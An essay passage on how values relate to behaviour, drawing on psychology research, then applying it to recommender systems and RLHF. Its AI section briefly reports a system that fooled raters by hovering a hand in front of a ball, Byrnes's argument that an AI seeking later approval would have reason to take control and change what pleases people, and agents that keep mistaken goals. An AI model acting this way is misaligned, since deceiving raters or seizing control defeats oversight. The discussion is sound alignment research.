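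The three researchers' own surveys in the Netherlands gave even weaker results. How much people said they cared about suffering and unfairness had no detectable relation to whether they volunteered or how many hours of informal care they gave. During the first Covid lockdown, people who valued fairness more reported keeping their distance slightly more strictly. Someone one standard deviation above average on fairness would be expected to be only 0.15 standard deviations above average on distancing. Questions about animals predicted what people ate somewhat better than general moral questions did, which suggests that part of the weakness comes from asking about values too broadly.

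Larger collections of data are consistent on the direction of the relation. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, which covers 176,216 people in 78 countries, found that people whose values and motives focus on others tended to report more helpful and less harmful conduct or attitudes. People with self-focused values and motives tended to report more of both the helpful and the harmful kinds. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* also combines studies of helpful and harmful behaviour, but it compares the motives behind them rather than measuring how strongly values affect either.

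In *Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report* (2024), a meta-analysis of 811,663 people, religious people were somewhat more prosocial, with an overall correlation of 0.13. The correlation was 0.15 when people reported their own behaviour and 0.06 when researchers measured it directly. Religiosity is not a value in Schwartz's sense, and a laboratory game may miss the kinds of help that religious people give. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a correlation between two questionnaires as evidence about conduct.

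The average may also hide people for whom a value matters a lot. Lee, Bardi and colleagues propose in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that values and behaviour are more closely related among people who consider the value highly important. Lake and colleagues found a similar pattern in how stable most values are. Someone who cares only mildly about tradition has little reason to act on it consistently and will mostly do what is convenient.

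Immediate reactions predict behaviour too. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025) combined 1,108 studies and estimated the effect of each kind of attitude while holding the other constant. Attitudes inferred indirectly, for example from reaction times, and attitudes that people reported each had a small effect of their own, with reported attitudes having the larger one. We should expect separate effects if there are two mechanisms, but also if the studies used two imperfect measures of one mechanism, just as two unreliable thermometers in the same room would each improve an estimate of the temperature.

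### Changing the value and watching what happens

A correlation between values and behaviour can't show that the values cause the behaviour, because people may work out what they value from what they have done, or their friends may influence both. Experiments that change someone's values or intentions and then measure their behaviour provide better evidence.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of people in the control groups, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 per cent. The effect on behaviour was smaller where people had less control over the behaviour and where habits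 could easily form. It seems to be smaller still for exercise, where Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found that interventions changed intentions by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.15.

These figures probably overstate the effect of intentions alone. A programme that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how, or introduce them to others who exercise, and either could change behaviour independently of the intention. An intention is also narrower than a value. Ruth could value second chances for years without intending to do anything in particular about them.

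In an experiment reported in 1971, Milton Rokeach asked students to rank a list of values. He then showed some of them that students typically ranked freedom well above equality, and suggested that people who did this cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Many of these students ranked equality higher when he tested them again more than a year later. They were also more likely than a control group to respond to a letter inviting them to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, though they had no reason to connect the letter with the experiment.

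Lighter prompts have been less effective. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* tested several established methods of bringing values to mind and found no strong or consistent effect on people's values or choices. The values people reported did correlate with their choices, however. Reminding people of a value may have little effect if the reminder gives them no reason to be dissatisfied with how they already act on it.

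The best evidence on the effects of reflection comes from students' lunch purchases. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic in a 50-minute class. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

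The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were mostly meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The receipts don't depend on students reporting their own behaviour accurately. Since the charity group's share did not change, studying just any philosophy probably would not have had the same effect.

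The averages are compatible with two different explanations. One is that a reflective value completely controlled behaviour in a few students. If the class persuaded an extra 14 per cent of students that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and all of them stopped buying meat, the overall share would have fallen by 0.14 × 52, or about 7 percentage points, which matches the observed fall. This assumes that they had been buying meat as often as everyone else. The other explanation is that a general feeling of unease slightly changed everyone's behaviour. The same fall would have occurred if every student had bought meat about an eighth less often, whatever they thought of the argument.

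The same researchers found a similar effect in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a study of 730 students who all read an argument for vegetarianism. Half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film had no detectable effect on this. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, while it stayed constant among students who hadn't taken the class. The fall was possibly larger among those who had watched the film. If a bigger sample confirmed this, it would mean that the film changed what students bought without changing their opinions about eating factory-farmed meat.

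Neither study gives much evidence of how long the change lasts. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) followed students for three years after a 50-minute talk on how meat affects health and the climate. Students who heard the talk chose meals with meat 5.6 percentage points less often than a randomly selected control group, and showed no sign of returning to old habits. Because the talk covered their own health as well as the climate, self-interest may explain part of the effect.

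Philosophers who specialise in ethics have presumably thought about moral arguments at length, but their behaviour only partly reflects their views. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) found that 60 per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy who said so. Considered values can change what people do, but they often leave most of their behaviour unchanged.

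### Four routes from a value to an action

Van den Berg and colleagues, drawing on an older model of ethical decisions, list four steps that must happen before a general value affects an act. The person has to notice that the value is relevant, judge what it requires in the situation, form an intention, and carry it out. Suppose each step happens 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The value will then affect the act in only 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, of the cases where it could have. The figures are invented, but they show how a sincere value could still predict behaviour poorly.

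The second step can fail even in someone who holds the value firmly. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty and would refuse to speed up a friend's permit. But if the friend and a stranger were drowning and only one could be saved, the same civil servant would not toss a coin to choose between them. Other researchers divide the process differently. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* cites a model in which behaviour matches a value when the value is accessible and the person interprets the situation in its terms and has enough control to act on it. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes values, once activated, as acting through attention, motivation and planning.

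Attention is probably the simplest of these routes. Hare, Malmaud and Rangel (2011) scanned people's brains while they chose whether to eat various foods, and sometimes told them to consider how healthy each one was. With that instruction, people turned down more unhealthy foods, and activity in the brain region that tracks a food's value depended more on healthiness. The instruction affected how much a consideration counted before the person decided, as the timing of taste and health did in earlier studies. It could do this without changing what anyone cared about.

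A reward learner could acquire this habit on its own. Attending to a feature is an action whose learned value should rise if it regularly leads to better results. But one salad produces no noticeable improvement in health, so the learner has very little reward to learn from. People who start checking the healthiness of food on principle have usually heard from others that it matters, and something more immediate has to keep the habit going until the benefits arrive, if they ever do.

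People can also commit themselves to a choice in advance. So can pigeons, which suggests that the ability doesn't require a reflective value. In an experiment that Rachlin and Green published in 1972, pigeons always chose two seconds of grain immediately over four seconds of grain after a four-second wait. But when they could peck a key beforehand to leave only the larger reward available, they did so if the delay before the choice was long enough.

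A common formula for the falling value of delayed rewards explains the reversal:

value = R / (1 + kD)

R is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1 per second, the small reward is worth 2 / (1 + 0) = 2 when the pigeon can have it at once, and the large one is worth 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. Ten seconds earlier, they are worth 2 / 11 = 0.18 and 4 / 15 = 0.27, so the pigeon prefers the large reward. An early peck commits the pigeon to the reward it prefers at that moment.

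The usual temporal-difference rule can't produce this. It multiplies value by the discount factor g for every second of delay, so the two rewards are worth 2 and 4g⁴, and adding ten seconds to both delays multiplies both values by g¹⁰. Whichever reward is worth more at the start stays worth more, so such a learner never has a reason to restrict its own later choices to guard against impatience. Reward learning can produce commitment only with a different rule for delay, or with cravings that make a reward larger when it is close.

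People often make commitments as plans, such as "if they offer me wine, I will ask for water". Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests of such plans and found that they improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. A plan seems to link a cue to a response much as a habit does, but a habit normally takes many rewarded repetitions to form, while a person can form a plan in one sentence. Model-free learning cannot create the link this way, but a model-based learner could if it foresaw the offer of wine and stored its decision for later.

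Avoiding temptation is less demanding than resisting it. In *A Stitch in Time*, Duckworth, White and colleagues (2016) asked some students to change their surroundings to make studying easier, for example by putting their phones out of sight. These students came closer to their study goals than students told to resist temptation by willpower. Reward learning can easily explain this strategy. After a bad evening, a person learns to assign a lower value to the bar where it started, and then to the street that leads there, so they begin to turn off earlier. Choosing surroundings one has never experienced takes more foresight, as when a student takes a room in a vegetarian household because she wants to stop eating meat.

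Over longer periods, people appear to choose much of their lives to suit their values. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) measured the values of police recruits, of psychology and business students, and of Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three cases, people's values suited the new setting from early on, before it had much time to change them. Police officers' values could therefore correlate with their daily behaviour because they joined the police partly for those values, and the job then required the same behaviour of everyone. Values would then have caused the behaviour through one decision made years earlier.

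Pride is the route Byrnes emphasises most. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class. With a discount factor of 0.95 a month, a reward 180 months away counts for 0.95¹⁸⁰, or about one ten-thousandth, of its full value, which is less than a free afternoon is worth. Byrnes adds that no discount factor would help, because this person has never been a doctor and so has no past reward for it. Something must make the class attractive now, and Byrnes argues that it is almost always pride in taking the first step.

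Some evidence suggests that pride has such an effect. In *Pride and Perseverance* (2008), Williams and DeSteno led some participants to feel proud of their performance on one task, and those participants then worked longer at a tedious one. If Approval Reward exists, reward learning can produce this effect, because the reward comes immediately and can train each step separately. But "almost always" seems too strong, because the thought of being a doctor can be pleasant now for reasons that have little to do with admiration. Someone who enjoyed looking after a sick brother has learned values for caring, hospitals and the relief on a patient's face. On Byrnes's own account, the brain combines familiar parts like these, so the new thought would be attractive immediately.

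*Bridging the gap between students' values and classroom behaviour* (2026) reports that students did not always behave in line with their values. How strongly concern for others was linked to supportive behaviour depended on students' autonomous motivation, meaning motivation to act for reasons they accept as their own. Motivation from outside pressure had a negative effect on behaviour or none. This is hard to reconcile with a crude version of the approval theory, in which students behave well simply to please the teacher. It fits Byrnes's version better, because in that version people experience the desires that bring imagined approval as their own.

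### Inventing reasons for what one has already done

After signing the petition, Ruth may tell herself that she did so because the hostel is dangerous. Psychologists have usually seen this kind of rationalisation as a way to protect one's self-image. Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* that it is also a way to learn. After an action that did not come from reasoning, a person works out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, and then adopts them.

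Making up a reason for an action afterwards can be useful because habits, instincts and social norms contain information that a person has never put into words. Suppose a man always crosses the road before a certain house because a dog there frightened him several times, though he no longer remembers this. If asked why he crosses, he may say the house seems unsafe. He has made the reason up, in the sense that he wasn't thinking it when he crossed. But it is true, and he can now use it in ways the habit doesn't allow, such as warning a visitor or choosing another route for his daughter. Cushman calls this a useful fiction, because the man treats an unreasoned act as reasoned and reasons better later as a result.

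The inference works like any other from effect to cause. Let B be the belief that the hostel is dangerous, and suppose Ruth initially gives it a probability of 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability after she observes her own signature is:

P(B | signed) = P(signed | B) × P(B) / P(signed)

Suppose she had found the petition online and signed it alone, and that she would do this with probability 0.9 if some part of her had registered a danger and 0.2 if not. Her signing would then raise the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. But her neighbour was waiting, and most people sign when that happens, so the probability that she would sign without having registered a danger might be 0.8. In that case the probability of B rises only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 0.33. An act that anyone would have performed under the same pressure therefore provides very little evidence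 about what is true or what the person wants.

Rationalisation therefore improves Ruth's beliefs only if she allows for the neighbour's influence. Nisbett and Wilson's passers-by did not notice that the position of the stockings had influenced them, which suggests that she may not. A habit can also contain bad information. Sam, who dreads coffee shops after a robbery, might conclude that people who go to them are careless with their safety. Cushman's claim about what rationalisation is for can be right even if the process often goes wrong, provided that habits and instincts are accurate more often than not. They may be accurate about dogs and spoiled food. They are less likely to be accurate in people who have profited from treating others badly, since the beliefs that would make their conduct reasonable are mostly false.

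If Cushman is right, reactions shape reflective values, an influence that most theories neglect. A person cannot question a model-free reaction or combine it with other facts until they have turned it into a belief. Ruth could turn her recoil into the belief that "prisons release people without anywhere to go, and some of them are desperate", which she could then check, argue about, and weigh against her cousin's story.

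### Does choosing change what people like?

Cushman's argument assumes that people adjust their desires to fit their actions. The classic evidence comes from Jack Brehm, who in 1956 had women rate household goods such as toasters, choose one of two to take home, and then rate everything again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Brehm explained this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people find conflicting thoughts unpleasant and try to reduce the conflict. Hundreds of similar experiments followed before *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the method would give this result even if choosing had no effect on people's preferences.

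Ratings are imprecise, and choices carry extra information about what people liked all along. Suppose a woman's true liking for a toaster is 7 and for a radio is 5, but she first rates both 6. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her answers are likely to be close to 7 and 5. The gap between her ratings would then grow from 0 to about 2, and the choice would seem to have pushed them apart even though her liking had not changed.

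Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate everything twice before they chose. Ratings of the item they later chose still drifted up, and ratings of the item they rejected drifted down, although the choice came too late to affect either set of ratings. To measure the effect of choosing, researchers have to subtract this drift or remove its cause.

Later studies corrected for this problem and still found an effect, though a smaller one. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of these studies and estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations. In an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read. The screen showed no destinations, so the choice could not have reflected their preferences. They still rated a destination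 more highly after being told they had chosen it, but not when a computer had made the choice. In a later, separate study, Sharot and colleagues could still detect changes in people's ratings of destinations two and a half to three years after a choice.

Choosing changes what people like, at least for holidays and household goods. Choice blindness experiments support this, since people in them come to prefer an option they only believe they picked. Reward learning doesn't obviously explain the holiday result, because nobody had been to the place they chose, and the temporal-difference rule updates values only when something better or worse than expected happens. One possibility is that "mine" already has positive value, and some of that value transfers to whatever the person connects with it. Another, proposed by Cushman, is that people infer from their choice that they like the option.

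The evidence is weaker for moral and political opinions, which are closer to the values discussed here. Dissonance researchers have often asked students to write an essay against their own view. In one version the experimenter stresses that they are free to refuse, and in the other simply tells them to write it. Students who felt free were expected to change their opinion more, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they had written. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated such a study with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Opinions did not differ significantly between students who had felt free to refuse and those who had not, but both groups differed from people who had written about something neutral.

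This counts against both dissonance theory and Cushman's argument. An essay written freely should be much better evidence of one's real opinion than an essay written under instruction, just as a petition signed alone is better evidence than one signed while a neighbour watches. People who learned sensibly from their own actions would therefore have changed their minds more after writing freely, but they don't seem to have done so. The simplest explanation is that writing an essay makes people think of arguments for the other side, and that these arguments have some effect whatever their reason for writing. On that account, signing the petition would make Ruth fear the hostel more if it asked her to write down a reason than if it asked only for her name.

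### How a change becomes lasting

A shift in one rating after one choice is much smaller than a change in values. Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, propose that lasting changes in values happen by an automatic route, an effortful route, or both. On the automatic route, people's surroundings repeatedly prompt a value, and people come to give it more weight without deciding to. On the effortful route, they deliberately think about the value, perhaps because someone has challenged it. In this model, five things can start the process: priming, adaptation to new circumstances, identification with a person or group, the wish to be consistent, and direct persuasion.

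Migration is an example of the automatic route. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues found more evidence of changing values among the Polish migrants than among the police recruits or the students, and suggest this is because moving to another country changes more of a person's life. A migrant whose new colleagues expect everyone to speak up in meetings may do it awkwardly at first, get used to it, and some years later value independence more than they did. The students who stopped buying meat after a philosophy class took the effortful route, because an argument led them to reconsider something they had done for years.

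Children can't choose their classmates, so schools are a good place to observe the automatic route. Benish-Weisman, Oreg and Berson, in *The Contribution of Peer Values to Children's Values and Behavior*, followed 15,008 children in grades 3 to 9. Children's values tended to strengthen in line with those of their classmates. For most values, classmates' values were also indirectly related to the behaviour that teachers reported, through the change in the children's own values. The exception was concern for others.

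DevelopmentAid's *From Behavior to Values* describes a European research project that builds on recent studies of young people, in which changes in behaviour appeared to lead to changes in values. The project is based on the idea that it may be easier to get a teenager to volunteer and let the value follow than to argue for the value directly. If that proves right, it would be good evidence for a version of Cushman's idea that works over months instead of minutes, though volunteering also brings new friends, new information and praise, which could also change a teenager's values.

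Values can also change because people try to make them fit together. In *Value systematization*, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo defines this process as learning to represent earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Someone upset by litter, whaling and the loss of a nearby wood to felling might come to see all three as harm to nature, and start to consider themselves an environmentalist. They would then have an opinion about a distant coral reef, which none of their original concerns covered.

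Ngo thinks two pressures compete in this process. People want a single principle that settles every case, for the sake of simplicity, but they also want to keep the values they already have, which is a form of conservatism. Scientists make a similar trade-off when they look for a simple theory that fits their data, with existing values here taking the place of data. Most people stop well short of the simplest answer. Utilitarianism, which reduces morality to welfare, appeals mainly to those who care a lot about simplicity, because it requires giving up many ordinary intuitions. People also systematize some areas much more than others, and rarely feel a need for a general principle behind their taste in food.

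The process can destroy a value it started from. Ngo describes a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only because it usually helps people, and then starts to lie whenever lying is useful. A commenter on the essay found it hard to see why someone who cares about honesty, kindness and fairness would replace them with a fourth thing that happens to summarise them. In the commenter's view, such a person might use the summary as a shortcut, but would keep checking that it still served the original values. The commenter thinks people lose those values mainly by accident, because they forget which was the shortcut.

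Ngo replied that the original values were never as definite as this assumes. Before systematizing, a person with two conflicting rules may have no procedure for deciding between them, and may not know what counts as a lie. A broader principle answers these questions and so changes what the words in the old rules mean. Another commenter observed that people can also settle a conflict by adding an exception, as experienced chess players do, and continue that way indefinitely without any overall principle. Both replies seem right about some people. Researchers could test which applies by giving recent converts to utilitarianism a chance to tell a lie that plainly does good. If the broad principle has replaced honesty, we would expect them to tell the lie without discomfort. If the principle is only a shortcut, we would expect them to hesitate, and some to begin doubting the principle.

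Systematization is difficult to describe as learning from reward, because the environmentalist may have gained nothing by caring about the reef. It resembles Rigoli's suggestion that people generalise from particular rewarded acts to an abstract value such as tradition. The feelings behind the original concerns could still come from reward, and the brain might extend them to the reef because it represents all these things as similar. Reward learning doesn't explain why people are dissatisfied with having several unconnected principles. People who have studied philosophy or science may feel this way because teachers praised them for consistency. The dissatisfaction could also be part of how the brain compresses everything it knows, including values.

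Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which broad values narrow. A person may begin by caring about friendship in general and end up caring mostly about four particular friends. Ruth's belief in second chances might grow into a view about punishment as a whole, or shrink to a lasting concern for her cousin and the two residents she gets to know.

### Whether it matters which came first

With influence running in both directions, a value and a reaction can each be partly the cause of the other. Suppose Ruth's immediate reaction to the hostel starts at −6 and her considered view at +6. Each month, her view affects what she does, for instance by getting her to visit, and that moves her reaction a fifth of the way towards her view. Her reaction also affects what she does and the reasons she invents afterwards, which moves her view a tenth of the way towards her reaction:

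new reaction = 0.8 × reaction + 0.2 × view

new view = 0.9 × view + 0.1 × reaction

After one month her reaction is −3.6 and her view is +4.8. After two months they are −1.92 and +3.96. Both eventually settle at +2, so she mildly favours the hostel and no longer recoils from it. Swapping the two rates, so that her view changes twice as fast as her reaction, makes both settle at −2. She then ends up opposed to the hostel in both feeling and belief, although she started with the same feelings and belief as before.

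In this example, the outcome depends on how much the recoil and the considered view differed and how strongly each affects the other, not on the recoil coming several days earlier. So "which came first" is a poor question to ask about an adult's settled values. Tracing a value back through earlier reactions, the choices they led to, the reasons the person gave for those choices and the habits that followed would not reveal a point at which reactions took over from considered views, or the reverse.

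It still makes sense to ask which came first in a particular change. The philosophy students heard the argument before they changed their lunches, and that order was essential to showing that the argument had an effect. Over a whole life, reactions come first, because babies react to things long before they can endorse anything. But this supports the one-mechanism claim only in the sense that reactions and values share an origin, and even there culture may be a second source.

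Researchers could instead estimate the two rates, but they would need to measure the same people's reactions, reported values and behaviour every few weeks, and to intervene separately on each. One group of neighbours might hear an argument for the hostel, while another spent a few afternoons there for an unrelated reason, such as a repair class in its workshop. If the argument changed people's reactions only when they went on to visit, that would show that values affect reactions through behaviour. If the visits changed people's stated values even when nobody asked them to explain why they had come, that would show that experience can change values without people inventing reasons for their behaviour.

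## What the answer changes for teaching human values to AI systems

An AI system that learns from people usually sees only part of the loop between reactions, values and behaviour. Suppose Ruth reads local news through an app that learns what to show her. In the week of the council's letter she opens every story about break-ins, so an app that learns from clicks will show her more of them. If it asked her on Saturday which articles were worth her time, she might pick one about former prisoners looking for work. If it asked her to list her interests, she might write "fairness" and then never open the articles that matched.

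Clicks and fast ratings mostly teach a system what attracts people in the moment. Considered judgements teach it what people endorse after thinking, and stated values teach it what they are willing to put into words, which depends partly on when and how somebody asks.

### When longer visits mean unhappier users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to the host of a party. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips may love them, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. A well-meaning host who goes only by how much people eat will refill the bowl either way.

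In their model, a user watches a stream of items, such as videos, and has two "selves". System 2 looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the user's real ones. System 1 reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to System 1, the user goes on to the next one before System 2 can consider leaving.

After each item there is a probability q that System 2 still wants more. Otherwise it has had enough, and any later items are worth nothing to it. Until then an item is worth v on average, and each item takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. System 2 therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each time it would like to leave, there is a probability p that System 1 keeps the user there for one more, which adds p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) unwanted items:

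items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

With q = 0.5, v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Probability that System 1 takes over (p) | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | +1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 5 | −1 |

As the videos become harder to stop watching, visits get longer and the user gets less out of them. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, so once p passes 2/3, a user who can foresee how the visit will go stays away. Engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero. This may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

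The platform could not detect the problem from session length alone. If better videos raised q to 2/3 and System 1 never took over, visits would also average three items but be worth +3 instead of +1. A host can safely refill a bowl of salad, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should ignore engagement. They suggest using other data, even in small amounts, to find out which content is more like chips.

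The model does not require two mechanisms in the brain. A single process would produce the same visits if the thought of the next video always came to mind and the thought of stopping came only sometimes. But the model does have to assume which set of preferences is the real one. Someone who thinks Ruth's recoil contains information her weekend conclusion missed would not want an AI system to discard that information.

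### What a rater's judgement stands for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's outputs. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model to score any output, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

Developers often leave it unclear why the raters' choices should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. The raters may be extending the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for, in which case the developers can overrule any rating they disagree with. They may be providing evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority, like a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developers a reason to act even if the developers think them wrong. Coyne thinks raters can have this authority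 only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers have agreed to accept their decisions.

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters call a joke offensive. If the raters are standing in for the developers, the other 40 have probably made mistakes, and the developers can settle the matter by reading the joke. If the raters are evidence of public opinion, the split is the finding, and recording only "offensive" loses much of that information. If the raters have the authority to decide, a majority may be enough, but the developers also have to consider whether the result is fair to the minority.

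On questions of fact, a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. If 11 raters are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. Coyne recommends dividing the work so that developers can treat raters as evidence on one question and as an authority on another.

The same distinction helps in choosing between quick and considered ratings. Quick reactions are good evidence of whether a joke will offend people who hear it in passing. Raters with authority ought to have time to think, for the same reason that legislators should. *Alignment is social* (2025) questions the whole approach of collecting and combining individual preferences, because that approach lacks a well-founded theory of how human societies work.

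Raters may also be mistaken about what the system did. In an early experiment, an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and people judged its attempts from a video. The hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, but raters thought it was holding the ball and approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the raters believed they saw. They assume that a rating is a sum over features of the behaviour:

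rating = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …

Each b is how strongly the rater believes a feature is present, and each r is how much the rater likes that feature. The behaviour's real worth is the same sum with the actual features in place of the believed ones. If a rater gives the hovering hand 10 because it seems to have grasped the ball, a system that ignores beliefs learns that hovering is worth 10, while one that models the belief learns that grasping is.

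If the rater also believed that the hand moved smoothly, the 10 could be made up of 10 for the grasp and 0 for smoothness, or 5 for each. A rating of a smooth movement without a grasp would show which split is right. Lang and Forré prove that such ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, across everything they see, vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Because nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, Lang and Forré suggest building an approximate one from the internal concepts of a large AI model.

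This formula has the same form as the weighted average that Byrnes proposes for the brain's first guess at a thought's valence, so it probably suits quick reactions best. It could correct for Ruth's recoil if she recoiled because she wrongly believed the residents would be violent. But the formula holds each r fixed, so it could not predict that she would care less about quiet streets after a week's thought.

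Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how raters arrive at their preferences. Their participants compared short drives in a simple game where each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose two cars start five moves from the goal. One drives away from the goal for three moves and picks up two coins, so it scores −3 + 2 = −1. The other drives straight towards the goal for three moves and scores −3.

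Raters who judge by points so far should prefer the first car, while those who judge by the quality of the decisions should prefer the second. The second car can still finish with 45 points, but the first can finish with only 41 unless it finds more coins. A learning algorithm has to assume which method raters use, and if it assumes the wrong one, it may learn that coins matter more than the goal.

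The researchers tried to make the raters' answers match the algorithm's. Showing people the relevant totals and training them both worked well, but in a follow-up the training did not fully carry over to a new task, perhaps because it was tiring. Rewording the question helped only in some cases.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they influence only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That assumption is safe in a game where the rules fix the points, but less safe for moral opinions, because people who defend an answer they never gave sometimes come to agree with it. The paper also cites research in which raters overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train a system. Ruth might read crime stories all evening and still give them low ratings because she doesn't want the app to show them to everybody else.

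### Predicting considered judgements from quick ones

Considered judgements take longer to collect than quick ones. If a considered judgement takes an hour and a quick one takes 30 seconds, a developer can collect 120 quick ones in the same time. In 2018, Owain Evans and colleagues suggested in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* that developers could collect many quick judgements and a few considered ones, and train a system to predict the considered ones. They gathered about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people, who made rough numerical estimates or judged whether political statements were true. They concluded that their data had serious limitations and that testing the idea well would need further work.

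The experiments in which people answered moral dilemmas twice suggest why this is difficult. In the figures given earlier, nearly everyone who first accepted the sacrifice still accepted it after further thought, but slightly more than half of those who first refused it also ended up accepting it. The best prediction of the final answer is therefore always "accept", which is right 85 per cent of the time, and knowing the first answer does not improve on it. A quick refusal makes a considered refusal more likely, but the chance of one is still slightly under half.

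A few slow judgements may be enough to teach a system about changes of mind that nearly everyone has. If people almost always regret the fourth hour of videos, the system doesn't need to ask each of them. But Ruth changed her mind partly because of her cousin, and other people's judgements would not reveal that. The problem remains even if Byrnes is right that deliberation is a series of snap assessments, because predicting Ruth's later judgement from a perfect model of her snap assessments would still require predicting which thoughts she would have.

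Another proposal also uses a little human judgement to direct a lot of automatic learning. An AI system learns mainly from signals in its environment, and users' reports of their satisfaction adjust which signals count as reward. Byrnes quotes this proposal in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* and thinks it will not work.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a difficulty that seems to apply here. If a powerful AI's only goal is for people to be pleased with its answer soon after they get it, it will try to be convincing, and people often find wrong answers convincing. A goal of pleasing them much later could be worse, because the AI would have a reason to take control and change what pleases them.

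If Herd is right that human values are the learned estimates of a critic, developers might not need so many judgements. *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests building an AI system with a similar critic, prompting it to think about human flourishing, and then directly raising the value its critic gives to whatever concepts are active. Herd acknowledges that developers would still have to define what people want, find the right concepts inside the system and worry about its values shifting later. The method also sets only how much the system values flourishing, so the system would need another way to judge whether people on Ruth's street would flourish more with the hostel or without it.

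### What reflection would do to an AI system's desires

A system that has learned the right values might still change them when it thinks about them. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that an agent trained on reward, without anything like Approval Reward, would change its desires very little. Wanting something mainly makes an agent more likely to get it, so an agent that wants to cure cancer will see that desire as useful and want to keep it until it has found the cure. Its desires about its own desires only follow from its desires about the world, so when it reflects, it finds nothing to improve except its methods.

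Byrnes thinks, more tentatively, that even conflicting desires would survive. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two projects, and each extra hour on a project adds less value than the one before. If it scores spending x hours on one project and y on the other as log x + log y, an even split scores log 25, while nine hours and one hour score only log 9. Losing interest in either project would be a disaster by the agent's present standards, so it keeps dividing its time between them.

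People, by contrast, can dislike wanting sweets or wish they enjoyed homework, mostly because of Approval Reward. On Byrnes's account, reflection lets people plan how to resist their urges and act on the desires they endorse, which can change their behaviour a great deal. People also accept that their values will change over the years, as long as the people they admire would see the change as growth. An AI system with a similar drive might change even more than people, because it would have more ways to modify itself.

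Either result could be dangerous. An agent without the drive would hold on to a mistaken goal as firmly as to a good one, and an agent with it might give up a good goal after reflecting on it.

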